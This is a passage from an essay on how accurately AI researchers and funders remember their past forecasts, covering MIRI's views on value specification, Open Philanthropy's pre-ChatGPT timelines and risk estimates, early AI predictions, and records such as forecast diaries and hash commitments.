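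One reader argued that someone who read the essays in 2024 knows what is in them better than someone who read them in 2008, and better than Yudkowsky, who wrote them. That is right about the text, but Yudkowsky has better access to what he meant. Seventeen years later, though, he is relying on memory for that, and his view of the subject has had a long time to develop.

#### What a preface does to an archive

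Yudkowsky signed and dated the preface, a retrospective account placed above the archived essay, so readers can tell it from the original. But almost everyone who opens the essay now reads the 2024 interpretation before the 2007 text, which makes it hard to read the story of the burning building afresh. Anyone who wants to know how the essay comes across by itself could give readers a copy without the preface, or look at how people discussed it before GPT-4, for example when LessWrong reran it in 2011.

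Edits to the body of a text cause a different problem. Barnett said in the comments that he had added clarifications to his post, and some replies quote sentences that have since changed. Bensinger quoted him as saying that GPT-4 is good at distinguishing valuable outcomes from others. In the current version of that passage, Barnett also says that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". A reader of the current post may think Bensinger ignored this claim, but Barnett probably added it after Bensinger replied.

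### Which claims the texts settle

Soares's abstract, the technical agenda and the smile story all show that MIRI expected advanced AI to understand what people want. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger remember this correctly, and Barnett agrees with them.

The agenda, the 2017 talk and the Arbital pages also show that MIRI treated specifying values as a real and unsolved problem, and Bensinger recalled that it was a nontrivial part of alignment. So it would be wrong to say that MIRI only ever worried about making an AI care. Barnett wasn't sure that anyone at MIRI claimed this. The closest he found was Soares's impression that people used to expect an AI to work out human values from Wikipedia, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

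Whether GPT-4 made progress on the problem MIRI had in mind depends on what it means to specify human values. If "human values" are the judgments of ordinary people and "specify" means having a function that reproduces them, GPT-4 did make progress, and the Arbital page about limited tasks suggests that MIRI would once have considered this difficult. If the values are those people would hold after long reflection, or the function has to be safe for a superintelligence to maximise, GPT-4 is little evidence either way. MIRI used the term for years without choosing between these meanings in any text that either side has quoted, so more quotations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question.

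Memory matters most when researchers recall how large a problem they thought specification was. Belief-recall bias would lead MIRI's researchers to remember it as a smaller part of their old worries than it was, because they now consider it small. Their accounts fit that pattern, but they also fit the possibility that the researchers always thought it was small and discussed it often because it was easy to explain. Telling these apart would require a statement from before GPT-4 in which Soares or a colleague said how much of the difficulty came from specification, like the one Soares thinks he made.

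## Can the past view of an organisation be recovered?

The three MIRI researchers who answered Barnett mostly agreed about what MIRI used to think. There is less agreement about Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, partly because its reports, leaders, staff and grants can each suggest a different belief.

In December 2025 Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong and on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In it he gave his account of Open Philanthropy's past views and asked for contrary evidence. He wrote that until ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy expected AGI to take 30 years or more and put the chance of AI ruin (roughly, AI killing everyone) at 10% or less. He thought these views controlled its funding and that it promoted them publicly. He said much the same about EA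 in general and its Oxford branch in particular.

Yudkowsky's main examples were two reports by Open Philanthropy researchers. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast, in her 2020 report, was 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of ruin at about 5% in his. Yudkowsky also recalled staff telling him in person that these reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to follow from it.

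He said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debates, forum posts by mid-level staff, or public statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. The last exclusion matters a lot because the strongest dated evidence against his account is a statement of almost exactly that kind.

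### Agreement on the numbers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted Yudkowsky's numbers. He wrote that if he had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole around 2020, they would be a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. He added that he had known more about its views at the time than the public did. But he did not think that it had set out to promote these beliefs, or that they had much affected its grants for technical research.

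Shah had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. He recalled asking a member of Open Philanthropy's staff for an opinion and getting no answer, because the person didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. Yudkowsky remembers nearly the opposite. Both memories could be accurate, since they involve different conversations and perhaps different staff, but neither man cited a record.

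Shah gave his own view in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He guessed a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about it. This supports his recollection that he has long thought the risk fairly low. But the 10% he attributes to Open Philanthropy is close to his own estimate of the risk from the year before, so he could have confused the two.

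### The reports

Cotra announced her report in *Draft report on AI timelines* on 18 September 2020. The report compared the computing power that companies could afford with several guesses, mostly based on biology, about how much transformative AI would need. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave its results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

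According to the 2020 announcement, the report's conclusions did not reflect an institutional view "yet". This is evidence that the report was not Open Philanthropy's official position in 2020, although "yet" suggests that it might later have become one.

Yudkowsky described Cotra's median as a date for AGI, but she was forecasting transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years rather than every 25. Matthew Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that this is a very demanding standard, and that a median of about 2050 for it still seemed reasonable to him. Another commenter guessed that Cotra's median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself would have been around 2056. Converting her forecast into one for AGI requires an assumption about how long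 the economic effects would take.

Cotra had changed her mind before ChatGPT. By 3 August 2022 her median was 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her new probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One of the main reasons was that Cotra now had a lower bar for transformative AI in mind, so the ten-year change is partly a change of milestone. Still, Yudkowsky's best example of a 30-year median had become an 18-year median almost four months before ChatGPT came out. (He did date the example correctly, to 2020.)

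#### A model finished before ChatGPT and published after it

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, and Open Philanthropy's list of its researchers' writings dates it to 2023. By that date, it is too late to count against Yudkowsky's account.

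But someone who had helped build the model replied that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and the report was basically final well before ChatGPT.

A cynic might say that Open Philanthropy held the report back until short timelines became respectable, but Shah thought two months was far too fast for this. A slow organisation would have had to notice the change in mood, revise its strategy, tell its staff, polish the report and get it past its communications team. But if the report was already basically final, someone only had to approve its release. The helper's recollection makes Davidson's work better evidence of what people inside the organisation thought, but weakens Shah's argument about why it came out when it did.

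Dated copies of the spreadsheet and the reviewers' comments could show what existed by a given date. They wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's test, though, because he had asked about views that controlled money or publicity, and an unpublished spreadsheet may not have influenced either.

### The leaders

Holden Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In reply to Yudkowsky, he quoted a post that he considered the best public description of his view as of November 2021. In that post, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100.

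His median was about ten years later than Cotra's. This supports one of Yudkowsky's more specific recollections, that leaders who disagreed with Cotra generally expected AI to take longer. The philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that most people around Open Philanthropy had shorter timelines than those in her report, but that group is much larger than the organisation's leadership.

Karnofsky was not confident in his median. He wrote in the same post that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 25% or 75%. He now thinks it is more likely than not by about 2031, and he conceded that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He also said that the 2021 post broadly described his view for several years before that. That claim rests on his memory, although it fits what he wrote in 2016.

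#### August or December 2022?

As evidence of Karnofsky's view of the risk, a commenter quoted his remark that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". But Karnofsky's post was dated 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it seemed too late to count.

Another reader then followed a link in the quotation and found that Karnofsky had first made the statement in August (commenters gave both 22 and 29 August as the date). Both dates are before ChatGPT's release, and once this was clear, one participant accepted the quotation as "decent-ish data". The commenter had chosen the December version because it turned a remark made in a particular context into a general statement, so a careful checker would quote the August wording.

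The link showed that this evidence dated from before the cut-off, but not that Yudkowsky was wrong. His account put the risk at 10% or less, and Karnofsky's range starts at 10%. Yudkowsky also objected that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Karnofsky agreed with a reader's description of what he had thought for most of the period, and added that the top of his range would now be lower, perhaps around 50%. August 2022 is very late in that period, so a statement from then can't show what he thought when he approved grants in 2017.

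### The grants

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He wrote that without that belief, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. A companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point, and Open Philanthropy later described the 10% estimate as something "we" think.

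A 10% chance by 2036 is compatible with a median of 2050 or later, so this does not contradict Yudkowsky's numbers. It does bear on whether they controlled the money. Suppose that a funder gives transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036, and thinks a grant would do ten times as much good if AI comes that early. The share of the grant's expected value that comes from the early dates is

(0.15 × 10) / (0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1) = 64%.

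The funder could make the grant mostly because AI might arrive before 2036, even if its median forecast were still 2050.

The factor of ten is invented, but Buck Shlegeris remembers many staff reasoning in this way. He thought most of the AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's numbers. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would have made very different grants if it had simply assumed that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10%. Karnofsky also recalled spending a lot of time on what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

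There is also some evidence that the later dates affected decisions. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Cotra agreed that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was a big deal and would change Open Philanthropy's priorities. If so, a median near 2050 must have been influencing those priorities. But she also said the organisation was working on projects that might convince it of much shorter timelines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it didn't want to hear about them.

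Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris that a funder who says AI is probably far off, but pays for research just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He thought this was partly because researchers know what their funder wants to hear. Shlegeris took this to mean that Yudkowsky's view didn't depend on the evidence Shlegeris had given about the grants. The reply does shift the question from which beliefs guided the grants to what effect the grants had, and old forecasts can't show that effect.

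Publicity is easier to check. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called Cotra's method the best one available for a "best guess estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive. He also wrote a follow-up for sceptics, arguing that the method could put bounds on the date but not pinpoint it. This is more publicity than Shah remembered, though it appeared on a personal blog and with a prominent caveat.

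### The Oxford forecasts

The clearest contradiction of Yudkowsky's account concerned Oxford. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord had run an exercise with eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Each drew a curve showing their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing the others' curves. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Ord read off the median year from each curve: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

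The median is 2034, 17 years after the exercise, and it stays the same if any one person is left out. Six of the eight expected AGI within 20 years. The sample is small and does not include Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, but these are forecasts from the time, not later memories of them.

Ord's record can also be used to check one of MacAskill's memories. The day before Ord replied, MacAskill recalled that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years away, which would be 2032. The median of Ord's own curve was 2034. MacAskill was close, and may have been rounding or remembering a different conversation.

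Ord's view of the risk fits Yudkowsky's account better. His book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is within Yudkowsky's limit. Yudkowsky had also named MacAskill as an example of "Oxford EA". MacAskill said his own timelines at the time had been wrong, but that nobody should treat him as representative of the whole group. None of this shows who controlled Open Philanthropy's money, since the people in Ord's exercise worked elsewhere.

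### Four meanings of "Open Philanthropy believed"

| Where we look | Timelines before ChatGPT | Risk before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Cotra's median in 2020: about 2050 | Carlsmith: about 5% |
| Leaders | Karnofsky's median in 2021: 2060 | Karnofsky in August 2022: between 10% and 90% |
| Staff | Many expected AI in under 30 years, as Shlegeris recalls | Many put it above 10%, as Shlegeris recalls |
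| Grants | Priority depended partly on a 10% chance by 2036, as Karnofsky wrote in 2016 | Mostly aimed at scenarios above 10%, as Shlegeris recalls |

Yudkowsky is right about the timelines in Cotra's report and Karnofsky's post. He is probably wrong if he means that Open Philanthropy chose its grants as though AI were certain to be 30 years away. But his question was mainly about the grants, and most of the evidence about them is the recollections of people with a stake in the answer.

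A better test would be to ask readers who don't know about this dispute which of the organisation's grants from 2016 to 2022 would have made sense only if AI might come soon. Nobody in the discussion tried this.

### Were early AI researchers wildly optimistic?

Claims about a whole field are even harder to check, because a field has no leaders or budget to examine. According to a common story, the first AI researchers confidently expected human-level machines within a couple of decades, so people should discount today's forecasts. In 2016 this was an obvious objection to Karnofsky's 10% estimate, and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser looked into it.

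Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of AI, then tracked down the original sources of many well-known predictions to read them in context. He also tried to imagine how he would have reacted to them at the time. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task.

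#### Famous predictions in context

Some of the optimism was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

An archived statement can have a secure date and still misreport what someone said. The most notorious AI prediction may be a fabrication. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser did not find. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot in the article, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and greatly exaggerated the abilities of the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor.

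Minsky later recalled that his view had been "realism", meaning that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He was probably right that the 1970 magazine article misquoted him, but the view he recalled was more cautious than the one he had published three years before it.

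Muehlhauser is less convincing about Herbert Simon, another founder of the field. In 1960 Simon wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to take every job, but it hardly weakens his claim about their abilities.

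#### Surveys, silence and selection

The earliest survey Muehlhauser found is from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median answer at 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys, though it notes that there seem to have been no answer options between 20 and 50 years.

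This is good evidence that most researchers were not wildly optimistic in 1972. It is much weaker evidence about views in 1960, because the field had some serious disappointments between those years. In 1966, for example, a critical report led the American government to cancel its funding for machine translation.

Public predictions from the period look different. In a collection that AI Impacts examined, the median prediction was for 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 were for sooner than that. If early predictions were no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be about 1 in 64. But people who make public predictions may be unusually confident. Most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one.

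Some sceptics did speak up. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard Minsky and another AI pioneer, John McCarthy, argue for more optimism and told them he was not at all converted.

Looking only at failed predictions makes past researchers seem even more optimistic. Suppose half of the researchers in 1970 had said 20 years and the other half 100 years. By 2016, every failed prediction would be one of the 20-year ones, since the others could not fail until 2070. Someone who collected only the failures would conclude that everyone in 1970 had been an optimist.

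The collection has other problems. Muehlhauser sorted its 65 forecasts into four categories: 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, so the 29 is probably a misprint for 19, which would also fit his statement that the first three categories make up about 70%. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and Muehlhauser thought people from a different social circle might have found quite different forecasts.

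Muehlhauser acknowledged that his study was short and unsystematic, and that he had not asked surviving researchers what they remembered expecting. He guessed that with under 15 hours of reading in the 1950s or 1960s he might well have believed the optimists, but that with over 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. Hindsight may have biased that guess. He recognised this problem when he wrote about Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI in 1965. He found Dreyfus's arguments impressive, but admitted that he would never know how they read to someone who hadn't seen the next 50 years.

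The study's conclusion also suited Open Philanthropy, which was about to make AI a priority. Karnofsky used it fairly carefully in 2016. He accepted that researchers had overestimated progress in at least one period and that his organisation might well have believed them. But he saw too few false alarms since then to abandon his 10% estimate. When he cited the study again on Cold Takes, he told readers that Open Philanthropy had produced it and that he was the organisation's co-chief executive.

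## Which records make a later account checkable?

Muehlhauser could study early AI researchers mostly through the forecasts they had published. Many researchers never publish a forecast, and some keep their forecasts secret.

One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it saw as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this confidential. They worried that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. Seven years later, the participant still felt unable to name the hosts or give specifics.

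Nobody outside that room can check this recollection as long as the audience keeps its promise. If it is accurate, a reader who relied on public posts from 2018 would underestimate how seriously the hosts took short timelines.

People also keep quiet for other reasons. An Open Philanthropy employee wouldn't tell Rohin Shah an opinion because they were trying not to influence grantees. Shah found this frustrating, and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to simply adopt a funder's beliefs. But he also avoids discussing timelines where possible, because he thinks the subject often polarises people and wastes time.

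Records of talks can disappear too. Another participant remembered Daniel Kokotajlo arguing for ten-year timelines in 2022 and saying, "I stand on the shoulders of Ajeya Cotra," but couldn't find a source. Kokotajlo replied in 2025 that he did think of his work that way. Because the reply shows only his view at that time, it can't confirm what he said in 2022.

Edits can also hide what people were replying to, as they did with Matthew Barnett's post about MIRI. In the Open Philanthropy thread, a commenter substantially rewrote a comment within about five minutes of posting it, then found that someone had already replied to the first version. The two sorted out the confusion.

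### How the gaps skew the evidence

Suppose that in 2018 there were 200 AI researchers, half with short timelines and half with long ones. If 20 of the first group and 60 of the second published their timelines, only a quarter of the published forecasts would be short. A researcher who later said "half of us thought it was close" would be right, but would seem wrong to anyone who checked only the published forecasts.

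Deleted posts cause a similar problem, because people have more reason to delete their failed forecasts. Someone who made ten forecasts and got three right has a success rate of 30%. If they delete five of the failures, their success rate looks like 60%.

Researchers whose accounts can be checked tend to write unusually often and precisely, as Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland do, and repeating a forecast probably makes it easier to remember. Accounts that can't be checked may therefore be less accurate. But checkers tend to pick accounts that already sound wrong, which makes researchers look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

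### What each kind of record preserves

| Record | What it preserves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on a public platform | The number, the date and the exact question | The reasons, and any question nobody posted |
| Dated list of probabilities | One person's view of several milestones at once | What the person meant by each milestone |
| Notes on each change of mind | The reasons the person gave at the time | Causes the person didn't notice |
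| Page snapshot or revision history | The wording before later edits | Anything the author changed before the first copy |
| Hash commitment | The exact wording of a secret text | Everything, if the author loses the text |
| Private messages | What people told their colleagues | The context, if someone selects which to release |

Financial decisions can also preserve expectations that nobody wrote down. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007), a reader recalled learning at school that people had known the First World War was coming, but had since seen a summary of a study which found that bond prices before the war did not reflect a high chance of it. Someone in the Open Philanthropy discussion wrote that its advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. If so, their trading records would show when they started betting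 that way, though not what year they expected AGI.

Notes on reasons would fill the gap that has caused the most trouble for Lifland, who recorded most of his medians but forgot why two of them had moved. An entry could be as short as this:

> As of 1 June 2026, my median forecast for AGI is 2031, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. I use "AGI" to mean a system as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work. My previous median was 2033, and I changed it mainly because coding progress was faster than I expected this spring. I would move back to 2033 if progress slowed for six months.

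The definition and the assumption about slowdowns matter as much as the number, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project found they had been assuming different things. Readers can use the last sentence to check whether the forecaster later responded to evidence as planned.

### How a hash commitment works

The participant who described the 2018 talk wished people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they can't make public. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a text. Publishing it lets someone prove later that they had written the text by that date, without revealing the text in the meantime.

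1. Write the forecast in full, including the milestone, the probability and the date.
2. Add a long random string to the text.
3. Run all of it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing even a comma gives a completely different fingerprint.
4. Publish the fingerprint somewhere that has a reliable date and that you can't edit, such as a newspaper.
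5. Keep an exact copy of the text and the random string.
6. Publish both when the forecast no longer needs to be secret. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

The random string prevents readers from guessing the text. If the text were only "My median for AGI is 2034", a reader could compute the fingerprint of that sentence with every year from 2027 to 2126 and see which of the hundred matched. A string of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

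A matching fingerprint proves that the text existed when the fingerprint was published, but not that the author believed it. The author may also have published fingerprints of other forecasts. Suppose a researcher publishes eight fingerprints in 2026 under different names, for median AGI forecasts of 2028, 2030 and so on up to 2042. If AGI arrives in 2034, the researcher can reveal the 2034 forecast and not mention the other seven. The revealed text would pass every check, and the researcher would seem to have predicted the date accurately.

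#### The World Cup account

A Twitter account did much the same thing without any cryptography. Before the 2014 World Cup final, it posted that Germany would win 1–0 in extra time, Mario Götze would score and there would be a goal in the second half of extra time. All of this happened, and the account presented it as proof of corruption at FIFA. But Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) reports that someone had taken a screenshot of the account before it deleted its wrong guesses.

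StatsChat's *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014) points out that none of these events was improbable on its own. If there were 15 plausible scores, 20 likely scorers, 3 ways to decide the match and 4 periods in which a goal might come, there would be 3,600 combinations, but someone could cover them all with 42 tweets by posting each guess separately and then deleting the wrong ones.

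#### One fingerprint for twelve presidents

Even a single fingerprint can match several forecasts if the hash function is weak. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (November 2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had correctly predicted the winner with a PlayStation 3. They published a fingerprint made with MD5, an older hash function, and promised to reveal the matching document after the election.

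They then explained that they had prepared twelve documents with the same fingerprint, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. They hid data in an image in each document and adjusted it until the fingerprints matched. They had started with eight documents and added four, including one for Al Gore, after that year's Nobel Peace Prize was announced. They were arguing that people should stop using MD5.

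Quirinus_Quirrell's January 2011 LessWrong post, *A Sealed Prediction*, used another function, SHA-1. One commenter suggested publishing fingerprints from several functions, and starting the text with a fixed phrase so that the author couldn't choose every word. Another commenter posted a fingerprint of all zeros for a prediction that SHA-1 would be broken, and would reveal the exact wording only after finding out whether the prediction was true.

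Stevens and colleagues had expected SHA-1 to fail eventually, and Stevens was on the team that produced the first two documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017. The fingerprint from 2011 is still fairly good evidence. Finding a second text to match an existing fingerprint is much harder than creating two matching texts together, so a cheat would have had to prepare both texts before publishing the fingerprint.

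A forecaster can seal eight separate forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, and a better hash function doesn't prevent this. To make it harder to get away with, the forecaster should state publicly, under their own name and next to the fingerprint, what question the text answers, when they will reveal it, and that they have sealed no other answer. If they don't reveal the text on time, readers can treat the forecast as a probable failure.

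### Does writing a forecast down reduce hindsight bias?

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people have to write their predictions down in advance, because telling them to avoid hindsight bias doesn't work. Robin Hanson replied that hindsight could also distort this advice, because it is easy to think of cases where a written forecast would have been valuable but harder to tell in advance which cases those will be.

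Writing down a reason may help even if the person never reads it again. In *Hindsight bias* (1988), Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked German biology students 88 questions, such as how long a hundred-mark note is. For half of the questions, the students also wrote a few words explaining their estimate, such as "as long as my purse". They learned the correct answers either straight away or a week later, just before they tried to recall their original estimates.

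The students' typical recall shift was 12% without reasons and 3% with them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from thinking about the reasons or from spending longer on those questions. The students also had to remember for only a week, which is much easier than remembering an AI forecast for ten years.

The shift was larger when students learned the answer just before recalling their estimate. If the same is true of AI forecasts, the week after a major breakthrough is a bad time to ask researchers what they used to expect.

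Hell and colleagues also describe an experiment that the psychologist Martin Davies published in 1987. People read descriptions of psychology experiments, and half of them wrote down their thoughts, particularly reasons for possible outcomes. Two weeks later, the notes did not reduce hindsight bias. But these people judged how likely the outcomes would have seemed beforehand, whereas the German students recalled an estimate they had actually made. Writing down reasons may therefore help people remember a specific forecast without helping them imagine not knowing the outcome.

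#### When reasons make people overconfident

Explaining a forecast in writing may also make people too attached to it. In *Can Investing Diaries Be Hazardous to Your Financial Health?*, Cipriano, Jiao and Gruca studied prediction markets in which some traders had to keep a diary justifying their forecasts. According to the abstract, those traders significantly overinvested in securities associated with their forecasts.

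An AI researcher who writes several pages defending a median forecast of 2040 might similarly become reluctant to abandon it. Kokotajlo has often changed his forecasts, so this isn't inevitable. A forecaster could reduce the risk by also writing down the best reasons the forecast might be wrong, though the diary study doesn't test this.

#### Do people look at their records?

A record can correct someone's memory only if they consult it. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Walters and Fernbach, 2021), 411 American investors recalled the returns on their two most important investments of 2019 and also reported the returns from their financial statements. They remembered average returns of 44.1% and 40.6%, while the statements gave 39.8% and 33.5%. Participants had to have access to their trading history, yet about 11% said they couldn't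 get their statements. The researchers inspected only two people's statements directly, so most of the "actual" returns are also self-reported.

In another experiment, Walters and Fernbach had some investors look up their past trades while others relied on memory. Those who looked them up were less overconfident and intended to trade less. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Investors’ Memories May Be Bad for Their Wealth* adds that looking up trades did not completely remove either the memory bias or the overconfidence.

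These investors looked up their trades because the researchers asked them to. In *Grading your own predictions*, a LessWrong post, the author admits to rarely returning to such records without a reminder. The author also tried to trace a popular claim that keeping a journal improves forecasting accuracy by about 19%. The claim was attributed to a journal article, but the author found only posts citing each other. A yearly calendar reminder to reread old forecasts takes so little effort that it is still worth trying.

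### Private messages that became public

Lawsuits sometimes expose what AI developers told each other in private. In February 2023 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that he had named it "Open" because it was meant to be open source. He sued the company a year later, and OpenAI responded by publishing some of its early emails.

In one of them, from January 2016, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He also thought sharing everything was the best strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it would help with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

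The email counts against any claim that everyone, including Musk, expected OpenAI to share all of its research permanently. It is weaker evidence of what Musk was thinking when he chose the name, because it dates from the month after OpenAI launched. His one-word reply also doesn't show that he agreed with every sentence. OpenAI selected these emails to defend itself in a lawsuit, so a careful reader would want to see the rest of the correspondence.

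People can also release private records voluntarily. In the survey that corrected Kokotajlo's memory of which title he had preferred for *AI 2027*, his colleague noticed that the web address listed for *What Superintelligence Looks Like* also included the year 2027. Kokotajlo had forgotten this, although it mattered to the argument over whether to put a year in the title.

### The costs of being checked

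Researchers who expect others to check their forecasts may write fewer of them or make them vaguer. Holden Karnofsky conceded that his 2021 timelines might count as bad, but he also observed that very few people had disagreed with him as specifically and turned out to look more correct. He thought Yudkowsky's statements implied short timelines but "tended to be vague and hard to interpret".

The critic who inferred a median from Yudkowsky's bet and kindergarten joke wanted to avoid judging people who joke more leniently than people who write 100-page reports. Another commenter objected that what Yudkowsky predicted is a question of fact, and that believing he made a forecast is neither a reward nor a punishment. The objection is right, since a checker who invents a precise forecast makes the record worse. A fairer rule is to leave vague statements unscored, so that someone who never gave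 a date can't be marked wrong about it or claim credit later for having been right.

Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of things that are wrong. That is reasonable if the person really doesn't know, but it's a problem if fear of embarrassment leads people to hide a useful estimate. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

Forecasting also takes time. Karnofsky compared himself to a trader who needs to decide whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk, but doesn't work out a full probability distribution for its future price. He argued that people can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts, and that excellent forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. Checkers therefore shouldn't judge someone's decisions by their forecasts alone. They should also accept a note marked "rough guess, five minutes' thought" without later treating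 it as a considered prediction.

Old forecasts can also damage other people's reputations. Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* traded credibility in 2027 for immediate attention, to the detriment of more cooperative people. Another participant replied that anyone who believes timelines are that short should say so loudly, partly so that they can "stand corrected when it doesn't happen". Authors can reduce the damage by stating their uncertainty next to the date, where anyone who quotes the date is likely to see it. If readers still misuse an old text, the author can add a dated note, as Yudkowsky did with his 2007 essay on wishes.

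One participant saw no defensible reason to complain publicly in 2025 about a funder's old timelines. Another answered that an accurate history can help people find and fix the mistakes that produced bad ideas. For this, the reasons behind a forecast are more useful than the predicted date, because people can't tell from a wrong date alone which assumption to change.
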